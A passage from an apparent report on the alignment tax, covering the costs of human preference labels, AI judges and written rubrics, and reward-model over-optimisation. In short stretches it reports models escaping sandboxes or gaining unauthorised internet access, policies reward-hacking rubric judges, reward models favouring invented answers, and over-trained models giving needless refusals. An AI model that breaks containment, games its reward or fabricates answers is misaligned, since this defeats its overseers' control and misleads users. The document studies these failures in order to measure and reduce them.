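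Here $N$ is the number of comparisons that end up in the training data, $m$ is the minutes one judgment takes, and $w$ is the hourly pay. The last fraction accounts for $k$ people judging each comparison, the data company charging $u$ dollars for every dollar of pay, and the developer throwing away a share $d$ of the data.

Without extras ($k = u = 1$ and $d = 0$), 100,000 comparisons at 5 minutes each and $20 an hour take 8,333 hours and cost about $167,000, or $1.67 each. If each comparison takes an expert 30 minutes at $100 an hour, 100,000 comparisons take 50,000 hours and cost $5 million, or $50 each.

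The extras multiply both bills. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. That puts $u$ at about 1.5. The discard rate is less certain. Lambert says only, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers throw away more of the early batches, when buyer and supplier are still settling the instructions. The table assumes that developers discard one-fifth of the data overall.

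| Cost of 100,000 comparisons | 5 minutes at $20 an hour | 30 minutes at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, one judgment each | $167,000 | $5 million |
| Pay, three judgments each | $500,000 | $15 million |
| With the data company's share | $750,000 | $22.5 million |
| With one-fifth of the data discarded | $938,000 | $28.1 million |

Having three people judge each pair is the most expensive of these extras. In the earlier example, it raised accuracy from 84% to 93%, but only because the raters' errors were independent.

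### What a ranking saves

OpenAI made its labelers' time go further by asking for rankings, since ranking four responses gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

If a labeler needs 2.5 minutes to read each response and no extra time to rank them, a pair takes 5 minutes and gives one comparison. A ranking of four takes 10 minutes and gives six comparisons, and a ranking of nine takes 22.5 minutes and gives 36. At $20 an hour, the cost per comparison is $1.67 for the pair, $0.56 for the ranking of four and $0.21 for the ranking of nine.

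This overstates the saving, because comparisons from one ranking are not independent. A labeler who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. In a ranking of nine, the 8 comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. There are 362,880 ways to order nine responses, so a ranking gives at most as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could provide. Per response read, ranking nine is therefore about four times as informative as judging one pair, while counting comparisons suggests a factor of eight. Even four is a generous estimate, since placing a ninth response among eight others usually means rereading some of them.

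Errors in comparisons from the same ranking are also linked. If a labeler misreads one of nine responses and ranks it last instead of first, all eight comparisons involving it are wrong. If the labeler misunderstands the prompt, all 36 comparisons may be unreliable. The roughly 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model contain at least 198,000 comparisons, and would contain 1.19 million if every ranking had nine responses. The number of rankings is a better measure of how much human opinion went into the model than the number of comparisons.

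### What developers pay

OpenAI put the human labour for InstructGPT at about 20,000 hours, which would cost $400,000 at $20 an hour. That labour averages 26 minutes for each of the 33,000 rankings and 13,000 demonstrations, or less if the hours include screening and evaluation. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains about 160,800 comparisons, which would have cost $268,000 in pay at $1.67 each.

These calculations are rough because developers rarely publish their costs. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The largest recent public preference datasets are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

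Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data, delivered weekly over six weeks, at about $500,000. If pay makes up two-thirds of the price, that buys 200,000 five-minute comparisons or about 6,700 half-hour expert ones, before any are repeated or discarded. Larger developers spend much more. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay from the time of Meta's Llama 3.1, mentions bills of more than $10 million for fine-tuning data.

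Some spending on preference data is wasted. According to an Interconnects essay, the AI company Hugging Face contracted for six weeks of preference data before the rest of its training process was ready. The team had to keep collecting comparisons of responses from models it had little confidence in, and the data did not meaningfully improve its evaluation results. The essay estimates that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a finished model.

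Preference data also goes out of date. It works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own tendencies and errors. Meta therefore collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A developer can reuse its software and instructions for the next model, but it has to buy at least some new judgments.

Hourly prices have risen as the tasks have become harder. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody said the company pays industry experts up to $200 an hour. At that rate, a half-hour comparison costs $100 in pay and about $150 including the company's share, which is 60 times the price of a five-minute comparison at $20 an hour with the same markup.

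### The market for human data

*Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, reports that there are no good statistics on total spending. It cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for that year, the vast majority spent by about five companies.

Mercor, a data supplier, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Its competitor Handshake was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million in January, as The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms.

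Preference judgments account for an unknown part of these sums. Handshake's contractors include lawyers and doctors who grade models' answers, work similar to that of InstructGPT's labelers. But developers also buy example responses, evaluations and, increasingly, material for training on tasks whose results a program can check. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, describes a shift from labels to tasks, simulated environments and verifiers (programs that check whether the model has succeeded).

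The same report gives some of the few published prices. Records of how users behave in an application sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $440), so 10,000 of them cost 10 to 30 million yuan. A recording of a complete piece of office work sells for about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). Buyers now calculate the return on each purchase and test what happens to a model without the new data, and they have blacklisted some suppliers for messy data. Such records cost far more than a preference label, but they show a model how to do a job rather than which of two answers someone liked.

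### Is human data more expensive than compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the compute for training leading models in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenue of major labelling suppliers, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total compute cost of training GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and other leading models of that year.

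The two totals cover different things. The suppliers' revenues include every kind of data they sold to every customer, including data for evaluations, failed experiments and unreleased models. Scale AI, for example, also has a subsidiary that labels images. The compute total covers only the final training run of each released model, as Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes. However, the revenues leave out annotators whom a developer manages itself, as Google has begun to do, and this lowers the data total.

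Counting only final training runs can leave out most of a developer's research and development compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share that three companies used for final runs. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and over roughly the following year 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

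If the developers in Zhu and Kang's sample all resembled OpenAI, labelling revenue would be about 0.3 times their spending on research and development compute (3.1 × 0.096). If they all resembled MiniMax, it would be 0.7 times. A cruder comparison also suggests that compute spending exceeded labelling revenue. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, nearly six times Scale AI's entire revenue of about $870 million.

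Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, and attribute this largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. That increase of $99 million is too small to explain an 88-fold rise in a total that includes Scale AI's $870 million. The figure may be an average of the suppliers' separate growth rates, and is not a reliable measure of the market's growth.

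Their two case studies have a similar weakness. MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 samples, using about $500,000 of compute. Zhu and Kang assume that a human-labelled sample would cost $100, so the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute, if people had labelled all of it. MiniMax did not disclose what it actually paid. By Denain and Wu's figures, the company spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year, ten times the hypothetical cost of the data. The other case, a database query model called SkyRL-SQL, needed only $360 of compute and 600 annotations, which Zhu and Kang value at $60,000.

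Human data can easily cost more than compute for a small final training run. Across a developer's whole budget, the 2024 figures suggest that human data costs less than compute, but still far too much to leave out of the alignment tax.

### How the compute premise has aged

InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, but this understates its relative cost. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time writing responses. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5–20%. With values near the middle of these ranges and a rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800 chip, GPT-3's pretraining would cost about $700,000 today and InstructGPT's fine-tuning about $30,000, just over 4% as much.

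OpenAI paid more for compute at the time because its chips were slower. In this calculation, the 20,000 hours of human labour, at $20 an hour, would cost 13 times as much as the fine-tuning compute and more than half as much as the pretraining. Labour has become more expensive relative to compute because the compute for a model of a given size is now much cheaper and an hour of human work is not.

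Jan Leike's guess that InstructGPT cost 5–20% of GPT-3's development budget is broader than either figure because it includes the RLHF software, hiring and managing labelers, and the researchers' own work. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model. If the same effort could align a model that cost ten times as much to develop, the tax would fall to 0.5–2%. Leike expected developers to spend more on alignment instead, because an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team. A growing alignment budget therefore does not by itself show that alignment has become harder.

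Compute for post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, has grown faster than compute for pretraining in at least one well-documented case. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, over five times InstructGPT's ratio of 1.8%. The cost of post-training is therefore no longer always negligible.

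Most of DeepSeek's additional reinforcement learning trained the model to solve mathematical problems, write programs and use tools. A developer with no interest in alignment would pay for that too, so the increase does not show that the alignment tax has grown fivefold. DeepSeek also made a variant, V3.2-Speciale, whose reinforcement learning used only reasoning data.

The tax is the amount the developer would save by leaving out the preference training. If that training took a tenth of a post-training budget equal to 10% of pretraining, the compute tax would be 1%, lower than InstructGPT's. It would have to take 18% of the post-training budget to match InstructGPT's 2022 figure. DeepSeek trains for reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage, and its report does not break down the compute by part.

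Only part of the cost of preference training is alignment tax. Customers preferred InstructGPT because it did what they asked, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to pay for much of the training anyway. But if training on tasks gives a model bad habits, the work of removing them is part of the tax, even though counts of preference labels don't include it. The compute tax of a current model could therefore be lower or higher than the compute used for preference training, and the total for post-training gives only an upper limit on the part of the tax incurred at that stage.

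### Calendar time

Time can be a greater constraint than money, since a developer cannot always shorten a delay by paying more. In Leike's account, the InstructGPT process fell from nine months to three. The steps he describes, from collecting prompts to the final human evaluation, mostly have to happen in order, though existing software and data shorten each one. Some delays are outside the developer's control. Data companies book specialists in mathematics and programming weeks in advance, according to Lambert, and a developer that postpones its data collection may lose its place.

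To finish the 8,333 hours of the cheap example in six weeks, a data company also needs about 35 people working full time. Finishing the 50,000 expert hours in the same period would take 208 people, all with the right expertise and available at the same time.

Leike also warned that the fall from nine months to three might not continue. The time saved comes from repeating a known process, and that process stops working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then need AI-assisted evaluation, and around the start of 2023 they were still building the tools for it.

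In 2026 two leading developers accepted delays for the sake of safety. Anthropic's chief executive announced in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its model weights (the files that contain a trained model). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on improving its successors.

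Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The actual delay may be shorter. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Anthropic has published nothing that settles the question.

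OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It did so because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. During the pause, the company strengthened its defences and tested them by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

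These delays were for safety and security in general, and neither company was waiting for preference labels or a reward model. Most of the delay also doesn't count toward Leike's time-to-deployment tax, which starts only once a pretrained model exists. Anthropic's delay comes before pretraining, and OpenAI's September pause was for containment, which would be necessary however well its models were tuned to people's preferences.

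## Replacing human raters with AI judges and written rubrics

A comparison that takes a contractor five minutes costs $1.67 in pay alone. A language model can make the same comparison in seconds for a few cents. Developers have used models this way since 2022. The practice is called AI feedback, or RLAIF when reinforcement learning follows. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same, because a reward model can learn from a language model's choices just as it learns from people's. How far this lowers the alignment tax depends on the quality of those choices and on how much human work is still needed.

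### How a model supplies a label

The developer gives a judge model a text containing a user's request, two responses marked A and B, and a principle for choosing between them. One early principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The text ends where the answer should come, so the judge's most likely next token is A or B. The developer then reads the probability the judge assigns to each.

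Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.20, with the remainder spread over other tokens. Dividing by the sum, 0.80, turns these into 75% and 25%. This pair of numbers is the label. The reward model then trains on the loss

$$L = -q \ln \sigma(g) - (1-q) \ln \sigma(-g)$$

where $q$ is the label's probability for A and $g$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(g) = q$, which for $q = 0.75$ means a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. With a single human vote, $q$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. The softer label therefore carries information that one vote lacks, namely how close the call was.

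Many developers have the judge reason in writing before it answers. This often makes its choices more accurate but its probabilities less useful, because the judge usually names a winner in its reasoning and then gives its final answer a probability near 0 or 1. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which capped the target gap between the two responses' reward scores at $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

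### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful outputs. They started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. The model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

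In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge model compared pairs of responses to 182,831 such requests, using one of 16 principles drawn at random for each pair. The reward model learned from these labels and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the preference data.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it lost little helpfulness. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing human judges with AI, because the standard for a good response had also changed. The people who produced the older labels had rewarded evasive refusals, while Anthropic told crowdworkers in the new evaluation to prefer responses that explained their objections.

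When trained on the AI labels for too long, the model scolded users or added stock reassurances to most of its answers to provocative requests. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses, and the model's behaviour seemed to improve.

### The comparison with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared human and AI labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 on labels from either humans or the largest version, for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The largest version judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and they averaged the results. Human evaluators then assessed the trained models.

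| Human evaluators' verdict | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Reply to a harmful prompt judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

The supervised model's harmless rate was 64%. On the first two tasks, evaluators who compared the two trained models directly had no significant preference. The advantage on harmlessness may be partly due to noise in the human labels, which came from the HH-RLHF collection.

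The judge did not have to be a stronger model than the policy. When a judge of the same size labelled the summaries, evaluators preferred the trained model to the supervised one 68% of the time. In a test on helpful dialogue, the judge was the checkpoint from which training began. It scored responses from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no reward model, and the trained model won 66% of comparisons, which suggests that a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes.

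Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure covers two GPT-4 queries of about 830 tokens each at 2023 prices, and the human figure is Google Cloud's charge for having someone read 304 words. The estimates leave out annotator training, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge.

A half-hour comparison by an expert costs $50 in pay, more than 800 times what the model would cost. The saving is largest for expert work like this, but there is also the least evidence there that a model can replace the person, because the evidence for equal quality comes from tasks that ordinary readers can judge. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommended treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

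### Scoring a response against a rubric

The first AI judges compared responses and picked a winner. Lambert describes how developers later applied the same method to evaluation and then to rubric-based rewards. With rubric-based rewards, common in 2025 and 2026, the judge scores one response at a time against a list of criteria written for that prompt.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Each criterion has a weight $w_j$, and the judge decides whether the response meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

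$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Take a user who has stepped on a rusty nail and asks whether a tetanus shot is necessary. A short rubric with these weights could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties the need for a shot to the date of the last one | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
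| Advises washing the wound | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists signs of infection that call for a doctor | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that bacteria, not rust, cause tetanus | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids claiming that small wounds are always safe | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** | **2.0 / 3.9 = 0.51** |

Each response meets three of the five criteria, so they would tie if the criteria had equal weights. Response A wins because someone gave more weight to the date of the last shot than to the explanation about rust. Training then makes responses like A more likely. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares each response's score with those of the others sampled for the same prompt.

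A human preference label covers two responses and becomes less useful as the model changes. A rubric is written for a prompt, so an AI judge can apply it to any number of new responses to that prompt, though each judgment takes compute. Judging 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts one criterion at a time takes between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts per pass. In the version that did best overall for Gunjal and colleagues, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave each response a single score, which would take 320,000 judgments per pass.

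The quality of the rubric also matters. On 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, a model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 scores reached 23.9%. Training with machine-written rubrics raised this to 32.0%, or to 35.9% if the model writing the rubrics could see reference answers. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%. Machines could thus replace physicians as rubric writers, but they did clearly better with reference answers, which in specialist fields often have to come from experts.

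### Rubrics against ordinary reward models

The HealthBench figures compare rubrics with a judge that had none, so they don't measure how rubrics compare with reward models trained on preferences. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times with the same prompts, settings and training compute, and changed only the reward. One version used Skywork, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. Another used rubrics written by GPT-5 and applied by a 35-billion-parameter judge. The full version added the judge's overall impression and small programs that checked things such as word counts.

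| Reward used in training | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Rubrics alone beat the reward model by 3 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from IFEval, which tests explicit instructions that a program can check. On WritingBench, where quality is a matter of judgment, the reward model scored slightly higher than rubrics alone, and the full version beat the reward model by only 0.6 points.

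Weng and colleagues also tested how well each method picks the better of several existing responses. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, rubrics alone scored 77.0, below both the same judge's overall impression (80.0) and Skywork (84.1). The combination scored 85.1. A list of separate criteria can miss how the parts of an answer work together, which an overall judgment may catch.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion, despite its title. Its experiments used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning step. Training on checklist scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, while training with an older Skywork reward model raised it to 82.0. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, the Skywork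 version scored much higher than the checklist version.

In the same experiment, when the same judge was used with nearly the same prompt but no checklist, the InFoBench score fell to 76.1, below where it started. The method had the judge score each item 25 times and averaged the results, which made judging the most compute-intensive part of the pipeline.

Written criteria therefore look most useful when the user's request can be broken into requirements. For assessing taste and overall quality, the evidence still favours combining the criteria with a judgment of the whole response.

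### Errors that AI judges make

AI judges make mistakes that a careful person would not, such as choosing a summary because of its position. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 models pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always picking the second. Averaging over both orders stops position from deciding the label, but the labels for those pairs then carry little information about quality.

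The bias toward length is harder to correct because human raters share it. The supervised model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. Adjusting for length cut the AI-trained model's win rate from 71% to 59%, so switching to AI labels did not reduce this weakness.

Judges can also favour text from their own model family. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which a panel of smaller judges reduced this bias and outperformed a single large one. It proposes using such a panel to provide the training reward, since most rubric training still relies on one fixed judge.

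Rubrics break a judgment into smaller questions, but the judge still has to answer them correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
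| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

If errors in medicine were independent, GPT-4o-mini would misjudge at least one of five criteria for 61% of responses, and GPT-5 for 32%. A single error can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose response B in the tetanus example mentions vaccination in passing and the judge wrongly credits it with the first criterion. Its reward rises from 0.51 to 0.77, above A's 0.74. Mahmoud and colleagues found many errors of this kind, in which the judge accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the required claim.

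Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both as the judge in training and as the grader for their main results. Some of the improvement could therefore come from answers that GPT-4o-mini scores too highly. A policy can learn to exploit such errors, and stronger judges reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

A judge also cannot enforce criteria that are missing from its rubric. In an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues with a strong judge, leading models chose the trained policy over the original model when given the rubric, but chose the original without it. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness and conciseness declined.

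Asking the same AI judge again is not equivalent to adding another rater. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 lines of reasoning per comparison and averaged the verdicts, agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. Bai and colleagues had earlier found a small gain from averaging five samples. A panel of AI judges, like a panel of human raters, helps only to the extent that its members make different errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as a strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges were OpenAI models, so a more varied panel might do better.

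Some of these errors may come from people, because most capable judges are assistants that developers have already trained on human preferences, which can reward flattery and confident-sounding mistakes. A reward can therefore still depend on earlier human labels even if it needs no new ones. The dependence is explicit in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trains both the rubric writer and the judge on pairwise preference data.

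### How much human feedback remains

Leading developers still collect human preferences in 2026, but they publish little about how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not specify whether people or models made the choices. Neither document reports what share of the preferences came from people.

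OpenAI's account of the 2025 GPT-4o episode shows that human feedback also entered training through the ratings of ordinary ChatGPT users. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained V3.2 on general tasks with a judge model and a separate rubric for each prompt. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale training now uses rewards from judge models and rubrics. These documents show that both kinds of feedback are in use, but not in what proportions.

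Experiments give a better idea of how few labels might suffice. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, 5,000 example responses and 4,000 human scores for training a judge. Over ten rounds, the model wrote its own prompts and responses, then learned from the responses its judge rated highest. Its overall score reached 8.22, against 8.25 for Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta trained with millions of human annotations.

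Yasunaga and colleagues replaced human labour with compute. Each feedback round generated 200 responses to each of 50,000 prompts, or 10 million in all. The overall score also came from an AI grader, GPT-4o, so it may reflect the blind spots of AI judges. The researchers concluded that good human examples remain essential.

People also check the results. Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the models in *Constitutional AI*, although none of them had labelled harmful outputs for the new training. A developer that also dropped human testing would have to rely on AI judges to check the AI judges' decisions.

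### What a written principle makes possible

The best argument for AI feedback may be that people can correct its principles, rather than that it costs less. Bai and colleagues pointed out that even when a company publishes tens of thousands of preference labels, nobody can read them and work out their combined effect. Sixteen principles fit on a page, so outsiders can read them and object to any of them. Anthropic published the current version of its principles, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in full and allows anyone to reuse it for any purpose.

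Written principles are also easier to change than human labels. Anthropic's older labels rewarded evasiveness, and new instructions to crowdworkers could not alter judgments already made. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, redoing 182,831 comparisons would cost about $122,000 with human raters, but about $11,000 with an AI judge using rewritten principles. The AI judge would also avoid the need to recruit or train new workers.

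Readers can't tell from a written principle how an AI judge will apply it. People disagree about what a wise and ethical person would say, and with AI feedback the judge's training determines which view is applied. Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could make it harder to see how decisions are made. They also described their choice of principles as ad hoc and wanted a wider group of people to rework them.

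Rubrics weaken the argument from openness in one respect. At 7 to 20 criteria each, 20,000 prompts have 140,000 to 400,000 criteria, most of them written by a model. No one is likely to read them all, any more than they would read that many votes. But when a trained model misbehaves on some type of question, a developer can find the criterion that rewarded the behaviour and rewrite it. Votes can't be corrected this way because they record which response won but not why.

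## The reward model and what happens when it is optimised too hard

A vote records which answer a rater preferred but not why, so a reward model can learn to predict votes from the wrong features. Length is the simplest example, because human raters and AI judges both tend to favour longer answers. A mild preference for length does little harm while the reward model only ranks existing answers. Training a policy to maximise the reward model's score magnifies the error, and past some point the answers get worse while their scores keep rising.

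### From comparisons to scores

Labelers compare a tiny fraction of possible responses, but the reward model can score any response because a single set of parameters produces every score. An update that widens the gap between two responses' scores also changes the scores of all other responses with similar features. If labelers preferred a detailed recipe and a detailed tax-form guide to vague versions of each, giving more weight to detail lowers the loss on both pairs. The reward model will then also score a detailed travel plan higher than a vague one, even if no labeler has read either.

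However, more detailed answers are usually longer. Suppose labelers always choose the more detailed of two answers, and in 90 of 100 comparisons it is also the longer one. A reward model that only counted words would predict 90 of the votes. The other ten are the only evidence that labelers wanted detail rather than length, and when many labels are wrong, ten exceptions are hard to tell from noise.

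In practice, the reward model learns to reward a mixture of useful content and other features, such as length. For example, it might give one point for each necessary step in an answer and another point for every 100 words. Adding a missing step in 50 words would then raise the score by 1.5, while adding 200 words of padding would raise it by 2.

Reward models can also favour invented answers over honest ones, a more serious error than favouring padding. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic study behind the HH-RLHF dataset, tested its reward models on pairs of answers written by people. In the worst case, one answer about US presidential elections admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search. The other pretended to have done the search and fluently gave the wrong number of electors.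 The reward models scored the second much higher. They had been trained only on text written by language models, which may be why they did so badly on an invented answer written by a researcher.

### Why a search for high scores finds the errors

Suppose a reward model is accurate except on one response in 1,000, which it overrates by 10 points. An ordinary test would barely detect the flaw. If a developer generates four responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 0.4% chance that the four include an overrated response. With 1,000 responses, the chance is 63%, and an overrated response nearly always gets the highest score. The reward model has the same flaw in both cases, but generating more responses makes the developer more likely to select one it overrates.

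Reinforcement learning reaches the same result gradually, by making high-scoring responses more probable. When the objective includes a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a known form, on which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, base their analysis:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

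Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $r$ the reward, $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty (the $\beta$ of InstructGPT), and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by $e^{1/\lambda}$ relative to the alternatives. If padding earns one undeserved point, the optimal policy multiplies the padded answer's relative probability by 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1, 7.4 when it is 0.5, and 55 when it is 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from training on a flawed reward instead of the true one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\lambda$.

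A real training run may end long before the policy reaches this optimum. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight to only 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. The limited length of training presumably did more than the penalty to keep their policies close to the starting model.

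### The split-data experiment

The most direct test for over-optimisation is to have people compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training. This is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also used a cheaper test. They divided their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against the first model and used the second only to score the same responses.

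The two reward models agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the first began scoring the policy higher than the second. By then the policy was exploiting features that the first reward model had learned from its half of the data.

They repeated the experiment with seven sizes of policy, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs they trained every policy against the largest reward model, and in the other they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored badly under the 52-billion-parameter reward model. A developer that plans a long training run therefore saves little by using a small reward model.

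Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss errors that both halves of the data share. If crowdworkers generally favour long answers, both reward models will give long answers higher scores, and their scores will agree even as the answers become more padded. Real quality could therefore have stopped improving well before 150,000 samples.

At an earlier stage of the same project, Bai and colleagues noticed over-optimisation when they read the models' output. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Much of this was due to how they had collected the data. Crowdworkers trying to provoke the model had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a very good reply to a harmful request. A flat refusal was easy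 to learn and scored near the top of the range.

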